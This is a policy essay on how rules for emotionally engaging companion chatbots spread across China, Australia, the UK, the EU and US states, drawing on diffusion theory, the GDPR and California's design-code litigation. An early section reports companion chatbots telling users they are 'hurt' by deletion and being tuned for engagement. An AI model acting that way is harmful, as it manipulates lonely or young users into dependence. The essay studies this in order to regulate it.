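# How rules on emotionally engaging AI spread between countries and states

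## What the rules cover and how a rule travels

Emotionally engaging AI refers to AI systems that hold human-like conversations and give the user a lasting sense of relationship, whether or not their makers sell them for that purpose. The best-known products are apps such as Replika and Character.AI, on which people chat with an invented friend, partner or fictional character. The term also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them the same way. Laws usually call these systems companion chatbots. Since late 2025, China, Australia, the United Kingdom and more than ten US states have adopted or announced rules for them, especially where the users are children. Many of the rules look alike, but it is harder to tell whether they are becoming more alike and how a rule from one place comes to appear in another. Answering these questions requires some ideas from political science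 about how policies spread.

### What makes a chatbot emotionally engaging

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, regardless of what its designer intended. Several features make a system more likely to do so. Memory lets a conversation pick up where the last one ended. A persona gives the software a name, a personality and often a face or voice. Some chatbots produce declarations of affection, and some apps message the user first.

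Another feature is resistance to ending the conversation. Knox and colleagues collect reports from Replika users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting the account, and whose chatbots had described themselves as "hurt by or fearful of such actions". One proposed cause is that companies tune chatbots to maximise engagement, as the makers of the Chinese companion chatbot XiaoIce did openly. The researchers offer their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

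The four main harms lawmakers name are dependence, manipulation, sexual content for minors, and material on suicide and self-harm. On dependence, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), a staff analysis of a draft companion chatbot bill, described rewards at unpredictable intervals as an addictive technique that the bill should restrain. Manipulation is a related worry because the software learns intimate details about its users. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered four companion providers to explain how they protect children from sexually explicit conversations and from material on suicide and self-harm.

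The fourth harm, mishandled talk of suicide, is partly a technical problem. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", and companion chatbots encourage long interactions.

It is unclear how often any of this happens. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), a guide to the new US laws from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy institute, cites a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion. It also cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adult users credited a companion chatbot with temporarily halting their suicidal thoughts. That finding is also self-reported, but it suggests a benefit. Legislators have mostly responded to individual cases, especially one.

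### The Character.AI death

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. He had spent months talking with a Character.AI chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, alleging that the conversations had become sexual and her son had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her suit and several similar ones. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement did not resolve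 whether the chatbot caused the death.

Officials in other jurisdictions took up the case much faster than the litigation advanced. About two weeks after Garcia sued, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, cited the death of "an American teenager" as a reason for its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Australian officials named Setzer in talking points for Character.AI, which appear in eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026). In California, Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the companion chatbot bill, cited the death as evidence of the danger to children.

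In an August 2025 letter to fellow senators (California State Senate, 2025), Padilla cited Setzer's death again, along with a newer case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died that April after long conversations with ChatGPT, which is not marketed as a companion. Padilla used his case to argue that the bill must keep covering general-purpose chatbots. Raine's death thus bears on how far a law should reach, while Setzer's is an argument for having one at all.

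### The parts of a rule

New York and California wrote the first US companion chatbot laws in 2025, and the two laws define the products they cover in different ways. New York's definition is based on memory and unprompted messages, while California's is based on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum considers California's test slightly broader and notes that it leaves unclear whether general-purpose products are covered.

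Disclosure means telling users that they are talking to a machine. By the Forum's count, six of the seven main US chatbot bills of 2025 required it, though the terms differ. Maine requires only a clear and conspicuous notice, with no set frequency. Utah requires one before the user can access the chatbot's features or when the user asks. Some laws also require reminders at fixed intervals, typically every three hours, that the companion is artificial or that it is time to take a break.

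A crisis protocol is a procedure for recognising talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help, usually a hotline. To recognise a crisis, a company has to monitor what people tell the chatbot, and it may end up storing very sensitive inferences about their mental health. The Forum warns that this could conflict with privacy law.

Limits for minors range from a duty to prevent sexually explicit replies to a complete ban on companion chatbots for children. No US state had enacted a ban by the end of its 2025 session. The effect of any such limit depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age range, including identity documents, estimates and signals from the device. If a law protects only users the company *knows* are minors, the company has a reason not to find out users' ages. The Australian codes avoid part of this problem. According to eSafety,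 they require a provider either to stop its chatbot from generating sexually explicit content or to use age assurance to keep children away from it.

The last element of a rule is enforcement. A public authority may impose fines, which in Australia can reach A$49.5 million for ignoring a direction to comply. A law may also give injured people a private right of action, meaning they can sue for themselves, as California's does. Two laws with identical duties can differ greatly in practice if only one allows private lawsuits.

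### Four ways for a policy to spread

Policy diffusion happens when one government's adoption of a rule changes the chance that another adopts it. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening essay of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, contrasts this idea with the null hypothesis that each government decides independently, based on its own circumstances. It then describes four ways in which governments' decisions could depend on one another.

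Through learning, a government copies a rule that worked elsewhere. For example, a city council might see that restaurants in other cities went smoke-free without losing customers, and pass the same rule. Through competition, a government responds to its economic rivals. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their closest competitors for investment had signed.

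Imitation, which Simmons and colleagues call emulation, means copying a leader because of its standing, with little regard for results. For example, many poorer countries ratified international conventions on welfare rights that they could not afford to carry out. Coercion is outside pressure, as when the US federal government got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway funds.

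*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) uses two examples to distinguish learning from imitation. A child who sees someone touch a hot burner and keeps away from it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated.

They also measured each mechanism separately, using antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They measured learning by the share of the state's population already living under local rules, and competition by the size of neighbouring cities without a rule, relative to the city itself. They measured imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had adopted a rule, and coercion by whether the state had legislated.

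All four mechanisms affected adoption. A city of 50,000 people had 59% greater odds of adopting a rule if its nearest bigger city already had one. For a city of 500,000 the increase was 34%, and at about 1.2 million the effect disappeared. Larger cities were better at learning. A state law that barred or limited local rules, known as preemption, cut a city's odds of adopting by more than 90%. Imitation also faded quickly. When Shipan and Volden lagged the variables by two years, its estimated effect fell by nearly half, while those of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

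The mechanisms are hard to separate even with data this good. When Shipan and Volden controlled for learning and the other mechanisms, the imitation effect shrank by more than half, so much of what had looked like cities copying a bigger neighbour was cities learning from other cities in general.

Chatbot rules are an even harder case. Shipan and Volden measured the *opportunity* to learn rather than learning itself. They justified this by arguing that antismoking rules had clearly succeeded, since cities seldom repealed them and health studies found benefits. It is too early to say the same of companion chatbot laws, the oldest of which date from 2025. A legislature can learn from another state's experience whether such a bill will pass, and perhaps how companies will fight it, but very little about whether it reduces harm to children.

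Competition also looks weak, at least in its classic form. It presupposes that a rule moves investment or trade, but a company gains nothing by relocating if the law follows its users. A state that houses AI companies may still worry about antagonising them. That leaves imitation as a strong candidate, and the urgency lawmakers feel makes it stronger. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) cites the political scientist Colin Bennett's observation that the more urgent a problem seems, the more likely governments are to copy a solution without lengthy analysis.

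### The Brussels effect

A rule can also spread through companies, with no second government involved. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave this route its name, after the habit of global firms of applying European Union rules everywhere. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet:

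1. It has a large and fairly uniform consumer market, one that companies cannot afford to leave.
2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to turn the size of that market into real influence.
3. It has the political will to write strict rules.
4. It regulates an inelastic target, one that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go elsewhere.
5. Production is non-divisible: companies would rather keep to one standard everywhere than make different versions for different markets.

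Bradford emphasizes the last condition most, and it can hold for several reasons. A legal remedy may be impossible to confine to one territory, as with a global merger. Separating the markets may be technically difficult or cost more than it saves. Some companies could easily separate them but choose not to, because they do not want to tell one country's customers that their interests count for less.

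For chatbots, the fourth condition clearly holds and the fifth is doubtful. A company can turn on break reminders or age checks in one state and leave them off in another. If a market is small and its law burdensome, the company can block the service there. But a model's responses to talk of suicide depend partly on training that affects all its users, and a change to that training is harder to limit to one place. Any Brussels or California effect will probably spread some parts of a law and not others.

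Bradford calls this spread through company practice the *de facto* effect, and the adoption of similar laws by other governments the *de jure* effect. The distinction also matters outside Europe. Convergence of law means that the rules of different jurisdictions come to require similar things. Convergence of products means that companies offer the same version of a service everywhere, whatever local law requires. Either can happen without the other. Companies may apply the strictest rule worldwide while legislatures continue to disagree, or two countries may pass the same text and enforce it so differently that users get different chatbots.

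Convergence of law is also easy to confuse with a general move towards stricter rules. Holzinger and Knill measure how alike policies are by their spread around the average, and how strict they are by the average itself. Suppose ten states start with no chatbot law, then five ban companion chatbots for minors and the other five require only a notice. Every state has become stricter, but the ten are less alike than when they started.

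### Shared shock or borrowing

Similar laws can arise without diffusion. Holzinger and Knill compare governments that respond to the same problem without copying each other to people who open their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm. Fabrizio Gilardi (2016) likewise warns that students of diffusion are not studying convergence, though convergence may be a reason to look for diffusion. The Setzer case was plainly a shared problem of this kind. Legislators in California and regulators in London and Canberra read the same story and worried about the same failure, and any of them might have thought of a duty to refer suicidal users to a hotline on their own. Both explanations can also be true, since a shock can prompt a government to act and the government can then borrow the text of another government's law.

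Shared wording is the best of four signs for telling them apart. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), a study of how American states advise their schools, counts the exact runs of five, eight and ten words that pairs of documents share. In one example, it shows copying among West Virginia's guidance, Utah's guidance and a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. Someone who compared only the two states might have concluded that one had copied the other. The counts also don't show who wrote a phrase first.

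Some shared phrases are better evidence of borrowing than others. All the 2025 chatbot bills with a disclosure rule required the disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous", but that phrase is standard in American consumer law, so it is almost no evidence of borrowing. The three-hour interval for reminders, which both New York and California use, is better evidence because nothing about the problem requires three hours rather than two.

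Official acknowledgement is the simplest sign of borrowing, but it matters what the officials acknowledge. A committee report that names another state's statute as its model would be direct evidence. Ofcom's letter mentions the Florida death, but it applies Britain's own Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, before the death. That looks like a separate response to the same event rather than borrowing.

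Timing is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. A later law may copy an earlier one, but laws can also cluster because lawmakers responded to the same shock. Enactment dates can also mislead. New York's law passed before California's, but California's bill already contained the three-hour reminder in March 2025, so the order of passage does not settle which drafters had it first. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, examined the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. The lists had a common descriptive core, but those launched close together were not reliably more alike. Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone cannot identify the mechanism behind it. Identifying the mechanism takes evidence of relationships among the adopters, such as a common template or a professional network.

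One such relationship is a shared drafter. A company or campaign group can offer the same model bill, a ready-made legislative text, to lawmakers in several places. A person can also link places. Garcia testified at several hearings for the California bill, according to Senator Padilla's office, and in his letter, Padilla describes her travelling "to statehouses and think tanks across the world". When she tells her son's story to a new legislature, she spreads news of the shock. If she or anyone else also brings the text of California's bill, the rule itself travels too.

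## Data protection law after the GDPR

Data protection law, the rules on how organisations may collect and use information about people, is the best-documented case of governments copying another government's law. Their main model is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. The GDPR requires an organisation to have one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a contract, for anything it does with personal data. People can see, correct and erase their data, and national authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law also covers companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU. This allowed an Italian authority to force the chatbot Replika out of Italy in February 2023, more than two years before New York and California passed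 their chatbot laws.

### Counting the laws

Graham Greenleaf, an honorary professor at Macquarie University in Australia, keeps the standard count of countries with data privacy laws. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025, according to his *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*. The total has grown by an average of 3.3 countries a year since 1973 and 5.4 a year since 2020.

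Countries adopted data protection laws faster after the GDPR, but the faster years account for only about 27 of the 172 countries. Most of the others legislated before the GDPR existed, many under the influence of older European rules. In *Mapping Global Data Law*, Hennemann, Lienemann and Spirkl (2022) chart the Council of Europe's Convention 108, which dates from 1981, and the African Union's Malabo Convention alongside the EU's own decisions. A country may have taken its European-looking clauses from one of these treaties.

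The GDPR's influence is easier to see in the content of recent laws. In *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*, an article from the regulatory news service MLex, Greenleaf counts 42 countries that have passed data protection laws since 2017 and calls almost all of these laws "strongly GDPR-influenced". These countries include Mongolia, Oman and Brazil. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones.

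These totals depend on what counts as a privacy law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 120 countries with such laws in 2017 and 137 in 2024, an increase of 17. Greenleaf found an increase of 42 over roughly the same period.

### How close the copies are

How much European privacy law has influenced laws elsewhere is a matter of judgment, and few people have tried to measure it. In a 2012 study, Greenleaf picked ten of its typical features, such as an independent authority and limits on sending data abroad, and looked for them in some thirty laws from other continents. On average, the laws had about seven. The study predates the GDPR, and its count gives minor clauses the same weight as major ones.

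Elizabeth Denham, a former British information commissioner, told Canadian members of parliament that many African and South American countries "are not copying and pasting the GDPR" but take inspiration from it, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. China also adapted the GDPR. Its 2021 law gives individuals many of the same rights, but it also makes companies pass a government security assessment before they send some kinds of data abroad.

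Enforcement often begins years after a data protection law passes. Ecuador passed its law in 2021, Indonesia in 2022 and India in 2023, but the IAPP lists new enforcement agencies in Ecuador and Indonesia, and the rules that bring India's act into force, among the developments of the past year or so. A study that compared only the statutes would have counted all three countries as converging with Europe before anyone was enforcing their laws.

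### Adequacy decisions

The EU can also reward similar laws through adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission finds that a country outside the EU protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Companies can then send data from the EU to that country as freely as they send it within the EU. Without an adequacy decision, they usually have to sign standard contract clauses and check that the clauses will be effective under the other country's law.

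The Commission examines the country's privacy rules, surveillance powers and courts, and checks whether an independent authority enforces the law. It must review each decision at least every four years, and the EU's Court of Justice can strike one down, as it did with two successive arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020.

Fewer than twenty countries and territories have an EU adequacy decision, including Japan, South Korea, Argentina and the United Kingdom. The legal changes a country makes to get one can be narrow. To obtain its decision in 2019, Japan adopted stricter supplementary rules for data arriving from the EU and left its ordinary law in place for all other data.

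### Which mechanisms were at work

Adequacy decisions put outside pressure on countries and also make them compete, since a country without one may lose data-processing work to a country that has one. CEPA, a Washington policy institute that maps the GDPR's spread, gives two motives for adopting European-style laws: keeping data flowing with Europe and shared concerns about privacy. Its map includes Albania, which replaced its 2008 law in December 2024 and said the new one aligned with the GDPR. Albania's case is about as close to coercion as the GDPR's spread gets, because the country is a candidate for EU membership and has to adopt EU law to join.

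The reward of an adequacy decision cannot explain most of the adoptions. Well over a hundred countries have a data protection law but no adequacy decision, and are outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where the GDPR applies directly. Some may hope for a decision one day. For a small country that does little data business with Europe, imitation is probably a better explanation, because the GDPR was a finished text from a prestigious source and drafting a law from scratch is expensive.

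There is less evidence of learning, in which governments copy a law because it has worked elsewhere. Europe's enforcement record does not clearly show that the GDPR worked. Legislators could have learned something narrower, that large technology companies complain about such a law but stay in the market. All of this is inferred from motives and timing, which is much weaker evidence than the statistical test that Shipan and Volden could run on antismoking rules.

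### What companies did

The GDPR fairly easily meets three of Bradford's five conditions for a Brussels effect: market size, political will and consumers who cannot move away. Of the other two, regulatory capacity varies between national authorities, and companies preferred a single worldwide standard for some parts of the law but not others.

Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Apple opened a page where Europeans could download their data that same month, and offered it to Americans in October. Facebook, by contrast, limited its legal responsibility under the GDPR. In April 2018 it confirmed that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America outside the law's reach by switching their contracts from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent. The *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune*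 blocked European readers. Later, when European regulators objected to the legal basis for Facebook's advertising, its owner Meta offered a paid version without ads to Europeans but not to Americans.

These choices follow costs fairly closely. A tool for downloading or deleting data is expensive to build but cheap to offer in another country. Companies could easily divide legal liability and advertising revenue by country, and they had good reason to. Even Microsoft's customers in Texas got a company policy that Microsoft can withdraw, and they have no European regulator to complain to.

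### Was the Brussels effect strong?

Sceptics can point first to the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based. Cullen International (2025), a regulatory research firm, compared 14 jurisdictions and found that all except the US had a comprehensive national data protection framework. Sceptics can also cite Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who argued in 2025 that the GDPR had raised data costs for European firms by about 20% relative to American ones. If American firms applied the GDPR to all their business, that gap should be small.

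Enforcement inside Europe is also limited. PPC Land, a marketing trade news site, reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, citing data from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totaling €47,000. Ireland, which supervises many of the largest American companies, has imposed billions of euros in fines, but the campaign group noyb says Ireland has collected only 0.6% of them.

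Defenders of the Brussels effect can fairly answer part of this criticism. Companies do not pay fines while appealing them, so a low collection rate partly reflects slow courts. Counting fines also misses the changes companies make to avoid them. The claim that other governments copy European law does not depend on fines, since legislators in Brazil and Indonesia started from the European text regardless of how Ireland was enforcing it.

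On this evidence, the GDPR strongly influenced the laws other governments wrote but had a less consistent influence on what companies did outside Europe. Those laws may also come to differ more from the GDPR, because the Commission has proposed significant reforms to it and a country that copied the 2016 text will keep the old version unless its parliament amends it.

### Replika in Italy

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened a case on its own initiative after press reports about the chatbot app Replika and preliminary checks. On 2 February 2023 it issued an emergency order that temporarily barred the app's maker, Luka Inc. of San Francisco, from processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot reply without processing what the user types, so the order amounted to a ban. Luka blocked access from Italy through the app and the website.

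According to the full decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka disputed the authority's jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority, and Luka said it had employees in the Netherlands. But it named no Dutch company or address, and its terms of service described a Delaware firm operating in San Francisco. The Garante concluded that Luka had not proved that it had a European establishment, so each national authority had jurisdiction in its own territory. As proof that Luka had offered Replika to Italians, the Garante cited a letter in which Luka reported that it had blocked them.

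In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy, make it easy for them to exercise their data rights, and put an age gate on every registration page. It had to add a cooling-off period so that a child whom the age gate turned away could not immediately enter a different birth date. It also had to submit plans for keeping under-18s out and for letting users report inappropriate replies.

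Luka had already responded to the Italian order by restricting Replika more widely and promising a stricter version for Italy. The difference between these responses bears on Bradford's fifth condition. Luka closed sexual conversations to anyone who had not been an active user on 1 February 2023. Replika was unavailable in Italy when Luka reported this, so the restriction must have applied elsewhere. For Italy, Luka promised a free version and a paid "romantic" version, neither with sexual content.

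The Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka in a May 2025 press release, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025). It had found that on the day of the ban Luka had not identified a legal ground for each use of people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy that was available only in English, and had no age checks. Users registered by giving a name, an email address and a gender.

The reasoning on age shows how a data law could apply to a harm it does not mention. The GDPR allows a company to process only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka said its purpose was to serve adults, but without age checks it also collected children's data, which it did not need, and so it broke the rule on data minimisation. The decision cites sexually explicit replies and reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot as evidence of how serious the breach was.

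This approach is limited because the decision does not make it unlawful to foster emotional dependence. It also does not require a crisis protocol or a reminder that the companion is artificial. An adult who had given valid consent and read a good privacy policy would have gained almost no protection from the decision.

The age checks were also still faulty after two years of supervision. When the Garante tested Replika again, it found that a child could register with a false birth date, enter the real one later and keep the account. The cooling-off period did not work in a browser's private mode. The Garante ordered Luka to correct these faults and opened a separate inquiry into how it trained its model. Luka appealed the decision.

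### After Replika

The Garante used the same approach against ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined its maker, OpenAI, €15 million in November 2024. The Rome court annulled that decision in March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). PPC Land explains that the court held that authority had passed to Ireland in February 2024, when Ireland recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base while the Italian case was still open. Other European authorities with open cases had already sent their files to Dublin.

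The ruling threatens the Replika fine less than it seems to. The court set the cut-off at the date of the final decision, and Luka had not proved by then that it had any European establishment. Other chatbot companies can still end an Italian case by opening an office in Dublin before that date.

Italy's other companion chatbot case, against Character.AI, began in November 2024, the month after Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI €158,000, about a thirtieth of Luka's fine. The OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026) lists weak safeguards for minors and insufficient age checks among the reasons. The company also failed to appoint a European representative and to carry out a proper risk assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, an entry in a tracker of digital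 regulation.

Outside Italy, authorities have done less. Britain's information commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice in 2023 over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, because Snap appeared not to have properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. The commissioner closed the case the next year after Snap produced a fuller assessment. In the Netherlands, the pressure on Snap has come from a non-profit, SOMI. *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend* (2026), an article by SOMI, challenges My AI under existing EU law.

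Character.AI's bankruptcy has since exposed a weakness in data protection law that fines cannot fix. In late 2026 the company put its platform up for auction, including the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Forty-two US attorneys general objected (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). European users keep their GDPR rights, but an insolvency lawyer quoted in *Character.AI* (2026), an article from the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, rates their chances before the American court as low. The article also raises the question of whom an authority would fine when the company is insolvent and has no European office. On 2 December Character.AI named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered over $32 million for the consumer platform.

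### What carries over to chatbot rules

If chatbot rules follow the same course as data protection law, governments will borrow definitions and duties quickly, but many will take years to find the staff to enforce them. Companies will probably adopt the cheap compliance measures worldwide, such as a button for reporting bad replies, and apply those that drive customers away only in the countries that require them.

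The spread of GDPR-style laws is a poor guide to how far chatbot laws will converge, because chatbot rules have no equivalent of adequacy. The EU could offer Japan easier data transfers in return for a similar data law, which was valuable because companies constantly need to move data between the two. No comparable trade depends on Japan's companion chatbot rules resembling Europe's. Governments also have no dominant chatbot law to copy, as they did with the GDPR.

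Most countries also had decades to work out what a data protection law should contain before the GDPR gave them a common version, while legislators working on chatbots have had barely a year. In the meantime, authorities in many of the 172 countries may be able to do what the Garante did without a new law, if their existing law covers foreign companies and they have the staff to open a case.

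## Children's design codes, from Britain to the American states

When the Garante moved against Replika in 2023, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already written a design code that set out how data protection law applies to children. A design code is a set of rules on how companies must build and configure online services that children are likely to use. The Children's Code, officially the Age Appropriate Design Code, came into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to adapt. California put much of its text into a statute in 2022, and four other states have since passed their own versions. These codes are the nearest precedent for chatbot rules, because they involve the same worry about children and many of the same companies, and American courts have been ruling on them since 2023.

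### The British code

Campaigners got the code into British law by pressing for an amendment while Parliament was debating the Data Protection Act 2018, which accompanied the GDPR. The amendment added a clause on children that required the ICO to write the code. Taylor Wessing (2020), a law firm, names the children's rights group 5Rights as one of the most prominent campaigners. Its founder, Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, led the debate, according to the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*. When the ICO published a draft, it already expected the code to become "an international benchmark", according to WiredGov's *ICO launches consultation on Code of Practice to help protect children online* (2019).

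The final code has 15 standards. Under the first, designers should treat the best interests of the child as "a primary consideration". Most of the others are more concrete. Companies must set privacy settings high by default, and keep location tracking and profiling off unless they have a compelling reason to turn them on. They must assess the risks to children in a data protection impact assessment, and must not use "nudge techniques" that lead children to weaken their privacy. They must also either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risks, or give every user the protections meant for children.

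The code covers online services "likely to be accessed by children" under 18, even if their makers intend them for adults. According to the ICO's *Introduction to the Age appropriate design code*, these can include apps, games, connected toys and news services. The ICO has set no minimum number of child users, but its guidance *Likely to be accessed by children* says the code does not extend to every service that children could theoretically reach. Companies have to judge for themselves whether enough children use theirs in practice.

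The commissioner wrote in the foreword to the ICO's *Age appropriate design code* that it "is not a new law" and explains how the GDPR applies to children. A company that ignores the code does not automatically break the law, but the ICO warns that the company will probably struggle to show that it complies with the GDPR. The penalties are those of the British version of the GDPR, up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for using the data of children under 13 without their parents' consent, but the conduct took place from 2018 to 2020, before the code applied.

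Parliament has since strengthened the law behind the code. Since 5 February 2026, the law has required services that children are likely to use to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they design their data processing, according to NI Business Info's *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. Mondaq, a legal news site, lists these matters as how best to protect and support children, their lower awareness of the risks, and their different needs at different ages.

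### California copies the text

California's legislature passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously, and the governor signed it on 15 September 2022. It was due to take effect on 1 July 2024, according to Inside Privacy's *District Court Enjoins Enforcement of the California Age Appropriate Design Code Act*.

Goldman, in *California's Age-Appropriate Design Code (AADC) Is Completely Unconstitutional (Multiple Ways)*, quotes a federal judge's observation that the California legislature took the provisions "directly from a law enacted in the United Kingdom". The wording supports the judge, since both laws use the phrase "likely to be accessed by children" to define their coverage. California's act also gives businesses the same choice on age as the British law. They must estimate it with "a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" or give children's protections to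 all consumers.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again*, a hostile account, describes a British baroness and film director who drafted California's bill and pushed hard for it. The British code had applied for only a year when California acted, so hardly anyone could have learned from its results. California's choice looks more like imitation, made easier by a finished text and a persuasive advocate.

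The ICO wrote the British code to explain a law, although the judge called the code itself a law. California turned that explanation into binding duties, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties.

The legislature also listed six indicators for deciding whether the act covers a service, and meeting any one is enough. For example, the act covers a service if, according to reliable audience data, a significant number of children routinely use it, or if it carries advertisements marketed to children.

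### The free speech objection

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2022. Its main objection was based on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from the government. American courts presume that a law is unconstitutional if it singles out speech for its content. To overcome that presumption, the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny.

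The risk assessment was the easiest part of California's law to challenge. The law required companies to study, before launching a service, how the service might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The industry group NetChoice argued that this turned companies into "roving censors", since they would have to decide which lawful content was bad for children and then suppress it. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* shows that a civil liberties group also saw the requirement as censorship by private companies on the state's behalf, though it welcomed the court's view that privacy rules unconnected with content are often constitutional.

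A federal district court blocked the whole act in September 2023, before any of it took effect. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept the block on the risk assessment but lifted most of the rest. The Supreme Court had just made it harder, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, to challenge a law "on its face", meaning in all its applications at once. A challenger must first establish everything the law covers, then show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

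On 13 March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the whole act a second time in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The judge reasoned that the coverage test regulated speech, because deciding whether children are likely to use a service requires looking at its content, and that every duty in the act depended on that test.

The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument on 12 March 2026 in the latest ruling, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Two of the six indicators depend on who uses a service, which a company can often tell from data it already holds. California pointed out that children can use Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo, none of which is mainly a publisher. NetChoice had not shown how the act would apply to businesses like these, so its challenge to the whole act failed.

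The court also lifted the block on the age-estimation clause. NetChoice had argued that companies would estimate ages to decide what children may see. The judges replied that the clause does not mention restricting content, and that a company can avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the children's protections. They left the constitutional question open and asked the lower court for a fuller record.

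Five provisions failed for vagueness, a separate objection from free speech, because a law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. Four restricted how companies use children's data. The fifth banned dark patterns, interface designs that undermine users' choices, where they lead children to give up data or privacy or to act in ways that harm them. The provisions relied on phrases such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children". California gave the example of using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The judges considered that an easy case and asked about lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. They also noted that some provisions referred to harm to "a child", so a company with millions of young users might be liable for harm to just one of them.

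California had tried to give "best interests" a settled meaning by borrowing from family law, where judges use the phrase to decide custody. The court answered that a custody judge examines one child's circumstances, whereas a company must decide in advance what is best for all children who can use its service.

The ruling took formal effect in early April, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), a law firm's alert. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), California may now enforce requirements for age estimation, high default privacy settings, child-friendly privacy notices, signals that tell children when someone is tracking them, and tools for reporting concerns. The risk assessment requirement, data-use limits and dark patterns ban remain blocked.

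Even the enforceable part of the act could still be blocked. The original act gave companies 90 days to correct a violation before the state could sue, and the courts have blocked that clause because it was tied to the risk assessment. The district court must now decide whether the legislature would have wanted the act without it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also notes that after an earlier ruling California agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement while NetChoice renewed its challenge.

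### How other states redrafted

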